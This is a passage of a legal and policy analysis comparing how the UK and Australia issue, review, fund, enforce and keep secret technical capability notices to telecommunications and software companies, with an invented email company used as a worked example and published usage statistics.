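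A company has a right to an outside assessment only if it has received a written consultation notice. It may therefore have no right to an assessment of a replacement notice, even if its systems have changed a great deal since the first notice.

### The assessment panel

A company that receives a consultation notice can request an assessment of whether the Attorney-General should give the proposed notice. It must do so in writing before the consultation closes, so a short consultation leaves less time to ask. The Attorney-General must then appoint two assessors.

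The Department of Home Affairs' latest annual report on these powers, *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 and Part 15 of the Telecommunications* (2026), describes the assessors as a retired senior judge and a technical expert. The Act sets a slightly lower bar than "senior" suggests, since a former district court judge with five years' service qualifies. The expert must know enough to judge whether the notice would breach the ban on systemic weaknesses, and must hold a security clearance at the highest level required of ASIO staff, unless the Attorney-General accepts a lower one.

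The assessors must consult both the company and the agency that wants the help. They must then give the greatest weight to whether the notice would breach the ban on systemic weaknesses. They also consider whether the requirements are reasonable and proportionate, whether compliance is practicable and technically feasible, and whether the notice is the least intrusive measure that would work. The Attorney-General, the company and the relevant watchdog each receive a copy of the report. The watchdog is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security for ASIO and the Commonwealth Ombudsman for the police.

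An Australian company can therefore get an outside expert's written opinion before it receives a notice, an option that section 255 doesn't provide for British companies. If the police wanted a messaging company to send a modified update to one suspect's phone, for example, the expert could examine whether the update would also install on other people's phones. A lawyer reading the proposal might miss that.

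But the panel only advises the Attorney-General, who must "have regard to" its report and can still give the notice if the assessors oppose it. If the assessors were right that the notice required a systemic weakness, that part of it would have no legal effect, but the company would have to argue that in court. The Act sets no deadline for the report beyond "as soon as practicable", and it doesn't expressly require the Attorney-General to wait for it. A court might well infer a duty to wait, since the assessment would otherwise be pointless.

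### Two ministers and no judge

The Attorney-General can give the notice only if satisfied that its requirements are reasonable and proportionate and that compliance is practicable and technically feasible. The Attorney-General must consider, among other things, whether the requirements are necessary, what the Australian community can legitimately expect on privacy and cybersecurity, and whether a notice is the form of industry assistance that intrudes least on people of no interest to the agencies.

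The Communications Minister must also approve the notice. The Attorney-General sends the minister a written proposal and can argue for it. The Communications Minister then weighs the aims of the notice against the company's legitimate interests and the effect on the efficiency and international competitiveness of Australia's telecommunications industry. The minister can approve orally, but must make a written record within 48 hours.

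Neither a judge nor a watchdog has to approve the notice. The former judge on the assessment panel takes part only if the company asks, and can't veto the notice. The Attorney-General must tell the relevant watchdog within seven days of giving a notice, but failing to do so doesn't make the notice invalid.

According to the Department of Home Affairs, approval by both ministers ensures thorough scrutiny, and a company can challenge the decision through judicial review. The Act directs the Communications Minister to consider commercial harm, which brings a different interest to the decision. But both ministers belong to the same government, which is also responsible for the federal agencies that request the notices.

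### The monitor's case for independent approval

The strongest official criticism of this arrangement came from *Trust but Verify*, a 2020 report by the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor. It concluded that the 2018 Act would be proportionate and protect rights properly "if, but only if" Parliament adopted the report's central recommendations, most of which concerned who decides whether to give a notice.

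The monitor wanted to move the power to approve capability notices from the Attorney-General to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The tribunal would also approve technical assistance notices, which agency heads issue. The tribunal would protect classified and commercially sensitive material, and it could rule on technical questions such as whether a tool would create a systemic weakness.

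A new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a retired judge with access to technical advice, would help the tribunal decide. The Commissioner would also oversee the use of the powers and publish guidelines. The monitor thought this would cost very little. Voluntary requests could stay the same, except for a standard form, because a company can refuse them.

Submissions from outside government almost unanimously favoured approval by a judge or an independent tribunal member. Several organisations told the monitor that their main concern about the notice powers was that no independent person was involved in the decision. Government bodies replied that the existing conditions on compulsory notices were effective and had enough oversight.

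The monitor had the better argument. Conditions such as proportionality and feasibility protect a company only if somebody applies them impartially, and the Attorney-General applies them to a proposal that the government's own agencies may have requested. The government also has little evidence for its reply when it comes to capability notices. The Department of Home Affairs recorded no such notices in 2023–24 or 2024–25, so there is no evidence from those years about whether ministers would follow a panel's advice.

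The proposal would also have gone further than the UK system by having the Australian tribunal make the decision itself, with technical advice available, rather than review a minister's reasoning as a British Commissioner does.

The digital rights group Access Now (2020) called on Parliament to act on the report. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the Attorney-General said when tabling the report that the government would not respond until the parliamentary committee had finished its own review.

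The PJCIS completed that review in December 2021. It backed the powers with more safeguards but, according to iTnews' *Gov holds off extending encryption powers to anti-corruption bodies*, left out the monitor's proposal to give the powers to anti-corruption commissions.

The law has not changed on the central question of approval. The 2026 report by the Department of Home Affairs describes the same decision by two ministers that the monitor objected to in 2020. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal that the monitor had planned to use, so a government that revived the plan would have to adapt it.

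A 2025 bill with almost the same name as the 2018 Act amends three other Acts, on interception, surveillance devices and criminal investigation. It does not change how notices are approved, though its name could suggest that it does. In October 2025 the PJCIS (2025) recommended that Parliament pass the bill without changes.

### Who pays

The UK government makes an "appropriate contribution" to the cost of complying with a notice. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, this can cover designing, buying, testing, running and decommissioning a system, as well as some overheads. The company must agree the contribution with the minister before work starts, and the minister must be satisfied that the planned capability will meet the notice. Officials may audit the company's spending, and an audit can include visiting its premises and interviewing staff.

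A "contribution" can be less than the full cost, so the company may have to pay the rest. The code requires a data retention notice or a national security notice to state how much the government will contribute, but has no such rule for a technical capability notice. The government doesn't have to contribute when a company expands or changes its network for commercial reasons. If the email company built its export tool and later moved to a new storage system to save money, it might have to pay to adapt the tool.

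The minister can also develop a common system for several companies to use. This may be cheaper than each company building its own, and it makes later security updates simpler. But a fault in the system would affect every company that used it.

Australian law is more generous by default, in that a company neither profits from complying nor bears its reasonable costs. Each notice names a costs negotiator, who agrees the terms with the company. For example, a company that spent A$3 million building an export tool and A$400,000 running it for a year could recover A$3.4 million, provided the spending was reasonable.

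If the negotiator would pay only A$2.5 million, an arbitrator would settle the terms. The two sides choose the arbitrator together. If they can't agree, the communications regulator chooses when one side is a telecommunications carrier or carriage service provider, and the Attorney-General chooses in other cases, from people or categories that the Home Affairs Minister has specified. For a software company, the minister who gave the notice could therefore also choose the person who decides its costs.

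The Attorney-General can also set aside the cost rule, the arbitration or both by declaring in writing that applying them would be against the public interest. Before doing so, the Attorney-General must consider the burden on the company, the reasons for the notice and the needs of the police or ASIO. The constitutional guarantee of "just terms" when the government acquires property still applies, but a company would have to show that the notice had taken property from it, and an order to write software might not count as taking property.

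On paper, Australia's rule is better for companies, because it starts from full recovery of reasonable costs, while the UK's starts from what the minister considers appropriate. Neither rule clearly covers the revenue a provider would lose if customers left after learning that it had built an access tool. For some companies, that loss could be far larger than the engineering cost.

Public payment also gives ministers a reason to keep the capabilities they ask for modest. That incentive is weaker under CALEA, which leaves carriers to pay for most equipment they installed after 1994.

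### Whose interests the consultation protects

Consultation gives the company that will receive the notice a real chance to correct mistakes. The company knows its systems better than officials do, and can show them that a demand is impossible or that a simpler tool would work. In both countries the decision-maker must consider its response, and in Australia the company can also obtain an outside opinion. These are worthwhile protections against an unworkable or ruinously expensive notice, even though ministers can overrule the company.

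The consultation rules do much less for anyone other than the company receiving the notice. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the minister to consult only that company, and the Australian consultation notice likewise goes only to the company concerned. Neither law requires consultation with the company's customers, its rivals or independent security researchers. Yet a badly designed tool may expose the customers' data, and a rival that uses the same software component may inherit the flaw without knowing why it exists.

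The company can't easily consult these people itself. In Australia, it is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison to disclose information about a capability notice, including the panel's assessment and report, without authority. The company can take legal advice and may be able to bring in a contractor to help it comply, but it could hardly consult its customers.

Both countries take outsiders' interests into account indirectly. The UK minister must consider the security of telecommunication systems and the protection of privacy, and the Australian Attorney-General must consider the community's expectations on both. Before making regulations on what notices may require, the UK minister must also consult the Technical Advisory Board, companies likely to receive notices and bodies that represent them. That consultation covers the kinds of obligation a notice may impose, but the danger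 usually comes from how a particular company carries out an obligation.

Customers also can't rely on the company to argue for them. Its interests overlap with theirs as long as it fears losing their business, but secrecy weakens that fear because customers won't leave over a tool they don't know about. In Australia, the company may also recover its costs, and the Act protects it from civil liability for what it does to comply with a notice. The company therefore has little reason to keep arguing or demand an assessment, and nobody else can demand one on the customers' behalf.

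The gap would also matter for computing power. If an authority proposed that a compute provider build a way to halt one customer's workload, the provider could explain how its scheduling software works and what the change would cost. But it might not know how often an AI developer saves its progress, and so whether a sudden halt would destroy ten minutes of training or several days. The developer would know, but rules like the British or Australian ones would give it no right to be consulted.

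## How a company can challenge a notice, and what binds it meanwhile

A UK company that fails to persuade officials during consultation can make the minister reconsider the notice after considering two outside reports. The company doesn't have to build anything during this review, but since June 2025 it can't change its service in ways that would make it less able to help the authorities. Australia has no such review once the Attorney-General has given a notice, so a company there must complain to a watchdog or go to court to challenge it.

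### The UK review step by step

A company has 28 days after receiving a notice to refer it back to the minister, in practice the Home Secretary. *The Investigatory Powers (Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2018* allow this if the company considers any requirement unreasonable. The company can refer the whole notice or one part, and its duty to comply stops only for the part it has referred.

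The minister must then consult the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner. The Board considers the technical requirements and what they would cost the company, and the Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the company and the minister give evidence, and must send their conclusions to each side. The company can therefore address a Commissioner, which it had no right to do when the notice was first approved. The Commissioner can set a deadline for evidence, and both the Board and the Commissioner can disregard anything that arrives late.

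The Board has at least six members from industry and six from government. The Investigatory Powers Regulations of 2025, which deal with codes of practice and reviews of notices, set a quorum of seven for reviews, made up of three members from each side and one other. If more attend, the two sides must still have equal numbers.

The same Regulations give the minister 180 days to complete the review, starting on the day of the referral. Within that period, the minister has 30 days to reach a decision, starting on the day the later of the two reports arrives.

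The minister, a Judicial Commissioner and the company must all agree to extend the 180 days. They can agree on any length and can extend the period again. The minister alone can extend the 30 days, but only in exceptional circumstances and never beyond the end of the 180 days. The *Notices regime code of practice* gives a change of Home Secretary and a terrorist incident as examples of such circumstances. If the later report arrives after day 151, the minister has less than 30 days left.

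After a review under section 257 of the 2016 Act, the minister can revoke the notice without anyone's approval, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve a decision to vary or confirm it. Under section 258, the Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the same judicial-review standard that applied to the original notice.

Here is how the steps might fall for Larkmail, an invented British email company that can read its customers' stored messages.

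| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The minister gives Larkmail a notice to maintain its account-export tool and extend it to a new video service. |
| 15 March | Larkmail refers the whole notice back. The 180 days begin. |
| 5 July | The Technical Advisory Board reports that the video tool would cost twice the official estimate. |
| 19 July | The Judicial Commissioner reports that the video requirement is disproportionate. The 30 days begin. |
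| 10 August | A new Home Secretary takes office and extends the 30 days, which would have ended on 17 August, to 3 September. |
| 3 September | The Home Secretary drops the video requirement and keeps the rest. |
| 10 September | The 180 days end. |
| 24 September | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves the varied notice, and Larkmail must comply. |

The last step falls outside the 180 days because the Regulations set no deadline for the Commissioner. According to the code, the company does not have to comply until the Commissioner gives approval.

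Section 257 doesn't specify a consequence if the minister misses the deadline. Larkmail's duty to comply would presumably stay suspended because the review would be unfinished, but the restriction on changing its service would also continue. That delay could hurt a company waiting to launch a product more than it would hurt the government.

A company that still objects after the review can take a claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, as Apple did over its own notice.

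### The restriction on changes during a review

Under the original 2016 rules, a company that referred a notice could keep developing its service freely. Before the minister decided, it could even finish a redesign that made the notice pointless. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* removed that option with a restriction that took effect on 20 June 2025.

During the review, the company must not make any change that would have "a negative effect" on its capability to assist with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the aim as preserving the status quo, so a company that was already helping must continue.

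Suppose Larkmail had planned to give its customers sole control of their encryption keys on 1 June 2027. It could then no longer have exported anyone's messages in readable form. The restriction would bar Larkmail from making this change between 15 March, when it asked for the review, and the end of the review in September. If the varied notice then required Larkmail to keep the messages readable, the launch might never happen.

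The restriction can also apply beyond the disputed part of the notice. If Larkmail had referred only the video requirement, it still couldn't have introduced customer-held keys for email, because the notice also imposed obligations on the email service. The review suspends the duty to create or maintain a capability under the notice, but existing warrants still bind the company, and investigators with legal authority can still demand the help it is able to give.

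Section 257 does not restrict changes during consultation, so a company that expects a notice has a reason to launch early. A rival that introduced customer-held keys in February could keep them during its own review and would not have to build a way round them, while Larkmail, a few months behind, would have to wait to introduce them.

### Expiry and renewal

The 2024 Act also limited UK technical capability notices to two years. Larkmail's notice would lapse at the end of 28 February 2029 unless the minister renewed it or added requirements to it. The two years include any time spent under review, so almost seven of the 24 months would pass before Larkmail had to comply.

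The minister can renew a notice only in its last 30 days, which for Larkmail would begin on 30 January 2029. The minister must consult the company again, conclude that the notice is still necessary and proportionate, and obtain a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The company can refer the renewed notice for another review.

Adding a requirement extends the notice for two years from the date it would otherwise have ended, not from the date of the change. If the minister added a requirement in December 2027, Larkmail's notice would run until 28 February 2031. A Judicial Commissioner would have to approve the addition, but the minister would not need to renew the older requirements until the notice ended, more than three years after the change. The minister must still keep the notice under regular review and revoke any part that is no longer necessary.

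*The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional Provisions) Regulations 2024* gave technical capability notices already in effect a new two-year period from 14 October 2024. The minister had until 13 October 2026 to renew them, add to them or let them lapse. Every UK technical capability notice now in force has therefore needed a Judicial Commissioner's approval at some point since October 2024.

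### Advance warning of product changes

Section 258A, also added in 2024, created the notification notice, which requires a company to tell the minister about certain planned changes a "reasonable time" before making them. The minister can give one to any operator that has assisted with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. The code narrows this to companies whose data is, or may be, of significant operational value.

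Under the 2025 Regulations, the changes a company must report are those that materially affect its ability to help, such as closing a service or keeping data for a shorter time. For example, the code says a company must report cutting its retention period from six months to five. A cut from six months to seven days would call for earlier warning. Companies with no more than 10,000 users, and no plans to exceed that number, are exempt.

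A notification notice requires less of a company than a technical capability notice, and the company has fewer protections against it. The minister must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, but no Judicial Commissioner has to approve it. The company can't refer it for review under section 257, and the notice doesn't expire after two years. The company can still complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

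### Do these rules delay security improvements?

Technology companies objected to the new rules before and after Parliament passed them. The trade association techUK warned in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* that the proposals could infringe other countries' sovereignty and make the UK a less attractive place to offer technology services. In a later government consultation, which drew 19 responses, several respondents argued that notification notices and the restriction on changes during a review would hinder innovation and necessary security updates.

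The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: Response to consultation* (2025) says that a notification notice gives the minister no power to veto a product. The notice is meant to give officials time to assess the effect on investigations and look for ways to reduce it. If a company is about to close a messaging service, for example, police can use their existing warrants before the data disappears.

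The government also pointed to the 2025 Regulations' exemption for security patches, which applies to notification notices. A company need not report a change that fixes a defect in installed software and leaves its intended functions unchanged. If Larkmail found that attackers could guess its password-reset codes, it could repair the fault at once without telling the minister. Permission to make routine security patches during a review appears only in the code.

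This answers the complaint about urgent repairs, but many security improvements are not repairs. Under the code, adding encryption falls outside the definition of a patch and might need to be reported. Even the cut from six months' data to seven days improves security for the customer, because it leaves a thief much less to steal.

A notification notice on its own is not a veto, but combined with a technical capability notice it can delay a launch. Suppose Larkmail gives the minister five months' warning of its switch to customer-held keys. Before the launch, the minister could consult Larkmail, obtain a Judicial Commissioner's approval and give the company a technical capability notice. If Larkmail referred the notice for review, the restriction on changes would block the launch until the review ended. Otherwise, Larkmail would have to comply with the notice.

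The Home Office stressed that the second notice would need its own consultation and would not follow automatically. These checks are worthwhile, but they don't prevent the delay. The government also argued that notices had operated for decades "without a demonstrable impact on innovation". This is weak evidence, because companies can't disclose their notices without permission and so can't easily demonstrate any impact. The industry's objection is therefore strong against the restriction on major security redesigns, but much weaker against a simple duty to give warning.

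### Complaints and court cases in Australia

Part 15 of Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 has no equivalent to the section 257 review. A company can ask for the assessment panel only before the Attorney-General gives the notice.

After that, it can complain about the police to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, or about ASIO to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. Both can examine records and recommend a remedy, but neither can cancel a notice. The Ombudsman also can't investigate a minister's actions, so a complaint to it could cover how police officers treated the company, but not whether the Attorney-General should have given the notice.

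The company must seek judicial review to have the notice set aside. Parliament excluded decisions under Part 15 from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which offers a simpler procedure and a right to written reasons. The company must instead rely on the High Court's jurisdiction under the Constitution or the Federal Court's similar jurisdiction under the Judiciary Act 1903.

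Either court could overturn a notice that required a systemic weakness, because the Attorney-General has no power to require one. Either could also intervene if no reasonable Attorney-General could have considered the notice proportionate. But neither court, nor any tribunal, could reconsider the merits of a lawful notice.

In Australia, starting a court case doesn't suspend the notice. The company must ask the court for a temporary order, and without one it has to comply or risk a penalty while the case continues. In the UK, a company that refers its notice in time gets an automatic suspension, which makes the process considerably safer for a company with a genuine objection.

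Australia's 12-month limit on notices gives companies some protection. The Attorney-General must also revoke a notice whose requirements are no longer reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. But a court case could take up much of that year, and a replacement notice could follow.

### When compliance would break foreign law

Australian law gives companies other than telecommunications carriers and carriage service providers a defence when a notice requires them to do something in a foreign country. Such a company can avoid a civil penalty by proving that the act would break that country's law. For example, a software company would have a defence if a notice required it to copy customer records at its data centre in Ireland and Irish law prohibited the copying. The defence would not excuse a refusal if the notice allowed the company's staff to make the same copy in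 Sydney and they could lawfully do so.

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has no equivalent to Australia's rule on conflicts with foreign law. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, the minister should instead consider foreign law when judging whether a step abroad is reasonably practicable, and work with the company to avoid a conflict. Companies told the Home Office that this guidance lacked detail, and it replied that such conflicts must be handled case by case. That leaves room for sensible compromises, but a company that can't reach one has less certainty than it would in Australia.

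### Enforcement in the UK and abroad

In the UK, if a company disobeys a notice, the minister can bring civil proceedings for an injunction or its Scottish equivalent. The 2016 Act sets no fine for disobeying a technical capability notice, but a company that defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. According to the Home Office, the government considered stronger enforcement in 2023 and decided that its existing options were strong enough.

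Whether the minister can use these proceedings against a company abroad depends on the type of notice.

| UK notice | Enforceable against a company abroad? |
|---|---|
| Technical capability notice for interception or for requests for communications data | Yes |
| Technical capability notice for equipment interference or bulk acquisition of communications data | No |
| Data retention notice (an order to keep communications data) | Yes, under the 2024 Act |
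| National security notice | Not applicable, as only operators in the UK can receive one |
| Notification notice | The Act doesn't specify |

The minister can enforce the restriction on a foreign company's changes during a review only if the notice under review is enforceable abroad.

It is less clear whether notification notices can be enforced against companies abroad. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* expressly allows data retention notices to be enforced "whether or not the person is in the United Kingdom". Section 258A, which covers notification notices, has no such words, so a foreign company could argue that Parliament didn't intend British courts to enforce one against it. Even where the Act allows proceedings, an injunction has limited practical force against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

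Australia can impose a financial penalty for refusing to comply with a notice, without waiting for a company to disobey a court order. A company must comply with a notice as far as it is able. For providers other than carriers and carriage service providers, the maximum civil penalty is 47,619 penalty units for a company and 238 for an individual. Parliament raised the penalty unit, which Australian federal law uses to calculate fines, to A$330 in November 2024. That puts the maximum at about A$15.7 million for a company and A$78,540 for an individual. The law also adjusts the unit for inflation every three years, with an increase due in July 2026, so the current maximums should be somewhat higher.

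The Australian authorities can also seek an injunction or accept a binding undertaking from the company, and the penalty provisions cover conduct outside Australia. Collecting a penalty from a company with no Australian assets would still be difficult.

A penalty of A$15.7 million could ruin a small software firm, but a cloud company with annual revenue of A$50 billion earns that much in under three hours. Such a company might rather pay the penalty than build a tool that would drive away its customers. An injunction would therefore probably be a stronger threat to the largest compute providers than the penalty.

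## Secrecy rules and the published record of use

The Home Secretary can use an injunction to enforce a UK notice and to stop the company from disclosing it. Australia instead makes disclosure a criminal offence, but it lets companies publish basic statistics and requires the government to publish its own.

### What a UK company may say

Under section 255(8) of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a company that receives a technical capability notice, and anyone who works for its business, must not disclose the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. The section sets no fine or prison term for breaking this rule, so the Home Secretary has to enforce it in court, usually by seeking an injunction.

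An injunction works best before the news is out, because it would protect very little afterwards. If officials hear on Thursday that Larkmail plans to tell its customers about a notice on Friday, they can ask a judge to stop it. The minister can enforce secrecy against a company abroad only where the notice itself is enforceable abroad.

As worded, the ban covers notices the minister has given but not proposals still under discussion. Officials could, however, ask a company to sign a confidentiality agreement before describing a proposal.

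The *Notices regime code of practice* gives examples of people the Home Secretary might allow a company to tell about a notice. They include a contractor helping to carry out the notice, other companies that have notices, and, in exceptional circumstances, a regulator. They also include other operators whose services the capability is likely to affect, so the Home Secretary could, but need not, let a company warn a rival that uses the same software component.

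The list also includes a legal adviser, where the company is considering or pursuing legal proceedings. Read literally, this means that a company should ask the Home Secretary before briefing outside lawyers on a case against the Home Secretary. The company needs no permission to tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

Because permission is discretionary, the minister can also choose which parts of a foreign government hear about a notice. In a 2026 letter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal about Apple's case, US members of Congress Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson wrote that the UK had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. The Tribunal's three judges quoted the letter in their judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). If the letter is accurate,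 the legislators who could change American law in response knew less than the officials negotiating with the UK.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Section 255(8) restricts what the company can disclose. The government follows a separate policy, "neither confirm nor deny", under which ministers and officials refuse to say whether a particular notice exists. Keenan and Basri (2026) stress in *The Ticker Tape* that this is a policy and not a law, and trace it to the government's treatment of intercepted communications in the nineteenth century.

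The policy works only if officials apply it consistently. Suppose a journalist asks the Home Office about ten cloud companies, one of which has a notice. If officials denied that the other nine had notices and declined to comment on the tenth, they would identify it. They therefore have to decline to comment on all ten, even though nine of the answers would do no harm on their own.

Secrecy has also shaped how the Tribunal hears cases. Keenan and Basri explain that after Edward Snowden leaked details of British and American surveillance in 2013, the Tribunal heard public argument on "assumed facts". The judges decided in public what the law would be if the alleged programmes existed, then applied their answer to the real facts in closed hearings. This let the parties argue some legal questions openly while the government kept control over what it admitted.

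The policy controls only what the government says, a weakness that officials can't fix by following it carefully. Section 255(8) binds only recipients of a notice, so a British company without one is free to say so. If nine of the ten cloud companies said they had no notice, the tenth's silence would reveal that it had one as clearly as a confirmation would.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

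The government gives two reasons in the code for not naming companies that have notices. Naming them could reveal what the agencies can do, and criminals might then switch operators. It could also harm the companies' commercial interests.

The first reason is plausible where switching is easy. A drug dealer who learned that Larkmail had an export tool could open an account elsewhere in ten minutes. But suspects may already assume that a company able to read its customers' email will hand it over under a warrant, in which case they would learn little if the company were named. Secrecy helps investigators most when a notice applies to a service whose users wrongly believe that nobody else can read their messages. Innocent customers also have the most reason to want to know about such notices.

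The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker. Much of the harm from disclosure would come from customers who leave because they dislike the capability, so secrecy protects the company by keeping customers from making an informed choice. A company that wants to speak, as Apple did, doesn't need that protection.

Both reasons are about naming companies, and neither is a strong argument against publishing how many notices are in force.

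### A freedom of information request about Apple

Members of the public can ask the Home Office about notices under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but they are unlikely to get an answer. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information, decided a complaint about a request for information on the notice reportedly given to Apple. The Home Office had refused to confirm or deny that it held any information, citing exemptions for security bodies, national security, law enforcement and commercial interests, according to the summary in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The Commissioner ruled that the exemption for security bodies entitled the Home Office to refuse.

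That exemption covers information that comes from, or relates to, any body on a statutory list, which includes MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The exemption is absolute, so the Home Office does not have to show that the public interest favours secrecy. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) explains that IPCO recently joined the list. A Judicial Commissioner must approve every notice, so information about a notice will usually relate to a listed body. The exemption therefore probably covers almost any request about a notice, even if newspapers have already reported on it extensively.

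The ruling is therefore poor evidence that secrecy about Apple's notice protected anything. Nine months later the Tribunal, which did have to examine the claimed damage to national security, confirmed that the notice existed, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

### What the British watchdog publishes

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, reports to the Prime Minister every year. His report for 2024 gives detailed figures on most of the powers he oversees. Public authorities obtained 3,058 targeted interception warrants, 3,028 targeted equipment interference warrants and about 345,600 communications data authorisations. There were also 27 bulk interception warrants.

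IPCO gives no 2024 figure for technical capability notices. Its main table of approvals and refusals has no row for them, and the 13 refusals it counts all concern other powers. Readers therefore can't tell how many notices ministers proposed that year, or whether a Judicial Commissioner refused any.

Leveson is more guarded about national security notices and will not confirm or deny that any exist. He still reports that the agencies and the Home Office have appropriate policies for operating "any such notices". He is therefore asking the public to trust an inspection without knowing whether there were any notices to inspect.

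He says more about Apple. In the report, he welcomes the Tribunal's decision in April 2025 to make the bare facts of the case public. He also objects to the word "backdoor", because the authorities would still need separate permission to obtain any data. He is right that they would need permission, but the security objection to a technical capability notice is about the means of access it would require the company to provide.

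Leveson also welcomes the rule that notices expire after two years, particularly for those whose details change little and which "would not otherwise come to our attention". This suggests that a notice could previously run for years with little fresh scrutiny, even from the office that oversees the system.

A yearly total of notices would help outsiders see whether ministers use the power sparingly, but it could occasionally hint at who had received one. If the number rose from 11 to 12 just after a popular messaging app launched, people would guess that the app's operator had received a notice. The risk is greater when only a few companies could be recipients, as with the largest compute providers. Publishing a range, such as "10 to 20", would remove most of that risk. A range seems no more sensitive than the exact number of bulk interception warrants, which IPCO already publishes.

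IPCO probably leaves out the number of notices because of the secrecy policy rather than deference to the agencies, since it is willing to criticise them publicly. Its report for 2025, published in late October 2026, criticised GCHQ for losing track of portable storage devices. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ put the losses "in the thousands" and that some devices may hold data obtained under the 2016 Act.

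### Australia's disclosure offence

Australia's disclosure offence, in section 317ZF of the Telecommunications Act 1997, carries up to five years in prison. It applies to companies, their employees and contractors, and the officials involved. It covers voluntary requests as well as both kinds of notice, so an employee could be imprisoned for disclosing a request that the company was free to refuse.

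The offence also covers disclosing that no notice exists. This prevents a company from using a "warrant canary", a regular statement that it has received no secret orders, which it would stop publishing if it received one.

The Act lets a company disclose what it needs to, without a minister's permission, in order to comply with the request or notice, obtain legal advice, take part in legal proceedings under these powers, or meet another legal requirement. The company can also speak to the oversight bodies. For anything else, it can ask for written permission to reveal specified details. An Australian company can therefore consult its lawyers without asking first, whereas the British code leaves it to the Home Secretary to permit that conversation.

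In Australia, a provider can also publish the total number of requests, assistance notices and capability notices it has received over a period of at least six months. A cloud company could announce that it had received four requests and one assistance notice between January and June, but not that New South Wales Police had sent all four requests, or that one concerned a murder. A British company would need the Home Secretary's permission to disclose that it had received even one notice.

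### How often Australia has used the powers

The Australian government must itself publish figures each year. Police forces made little use of the powers at first, giving seven requests between December 2018 and June 2019 and 11 in the following year. The Department of Home Affairs' *Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) has the latest figures, with 60 requests in 2023–24 and 58 in 2024–25 from police forces and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission (ACIC), a federal body that investigates organised crime.

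| Agency | Requests, 2023–24 | Requests, 2024–25 | Assistance notices, 2023–24 | Assistance notices, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Police | 47 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| ACIC | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Victoria Police | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Australia Police | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australian Federal Police | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| South Australia Police | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **58** | **2** | **0** |

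The department recorded no technical capability notices in either year.

New South Wales police gave 74 per cent of the requests in 2024–25, though the state has less than a third of Australia's population. Queensland Police, who serve the third most populous state, gave none in either year. Differences in crime can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so much of it probably reflects how each force works. A force with a specialist team that knows the procedure will use it more often.

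Of the 58 requests in 2024–25, 23 concerned homicide, 11 illegal drugs, seven sexual assault and only two terrorism. Requests were rare compared with ordinary surveillance. Australian agencies obtained 2,726 interception warrants in the same year, about 47 for every request.

The two assistance notices given in 2023–24 were the federal police's first, according to MLex's *Australia's federal police use decryption laws for first time, government reveals* (2025). MLex adds that only a state force had used the law before. This can be true only of compulsory notices, because the federal police had given requests in earlier years. If MLex meant notices, a state force had already given at least one.

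### What the figures leave out

The largest gap in the published record is the intelligence agencies' use of these powers. Australia's reporting duty covers requests and assistance notices from the police and the ACIC, and capability notices intended to help those bodies. It does not cover ASIO's use of any of the three instruments, or voluntary requests from the Australian Secret Intelligence Service and the Australian Signals Directorate.

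The Department of Home Affairs states without qualification that there were no capability notices in 2023–24 or 2024–25, but the law would not have required it to count one given solely to help ASIO. We can safely conclude only that the Attorney-General gave none on behalf of the police or the ACIC.

ASIO has used the Act. In February 2020 its director-general, Mike Burgess, said in a public speech that the agency had needed the new powers within ten days of their taking effect. He did not say which instrument ASIO had used.

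The sources also disagree about which bodies count as interception agencies. The department's annual report excludes anti-corruption commissions from these powers, which conflicts with the longer list attributed earlier to the March 2025 text of the Act. The published figures show no use by those commissions, so the totals are the same whichever list is correct.

Even for the police, the published figures count only requests and notices. They don't show how many companies received requests, what the police asked them to do, or how many refused. A request to explain a file format and a request to write new software each count as one. The figures also exclude proposals that never became notices, such as a proposed capability notice that the Attorney-General dropped after consulting the company.

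Two watchdogs have considerably more information than is published. Agencies must tell the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or the Commonwealth Ombudsman whenever they give, vary, extend or revoke a request or notice. The Inspector-General could therefore count ASIO's notices without asking ASIO for more information.

### Two readings of the zeros

The absence of capability notices may be due to the threat of compulsion, which leads companies to accept voluntary requests. A company that expects an order if it refuses has reason to agree and get legal protection and payment on friendlier terms. If so, the strongest power is useful even if no Attorney-General ever uses it, much as the prospect of a trial leads people to settle lawsuits.

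Alternatively, the power may be unnecessary. Companies may agree to requests because they want to help solve murders, or because a formal request protects them from being sued by customers. The police may also need only tools that companies already have. If so, Parliament could repeal the power to issue capability notices with little effect on investigations.

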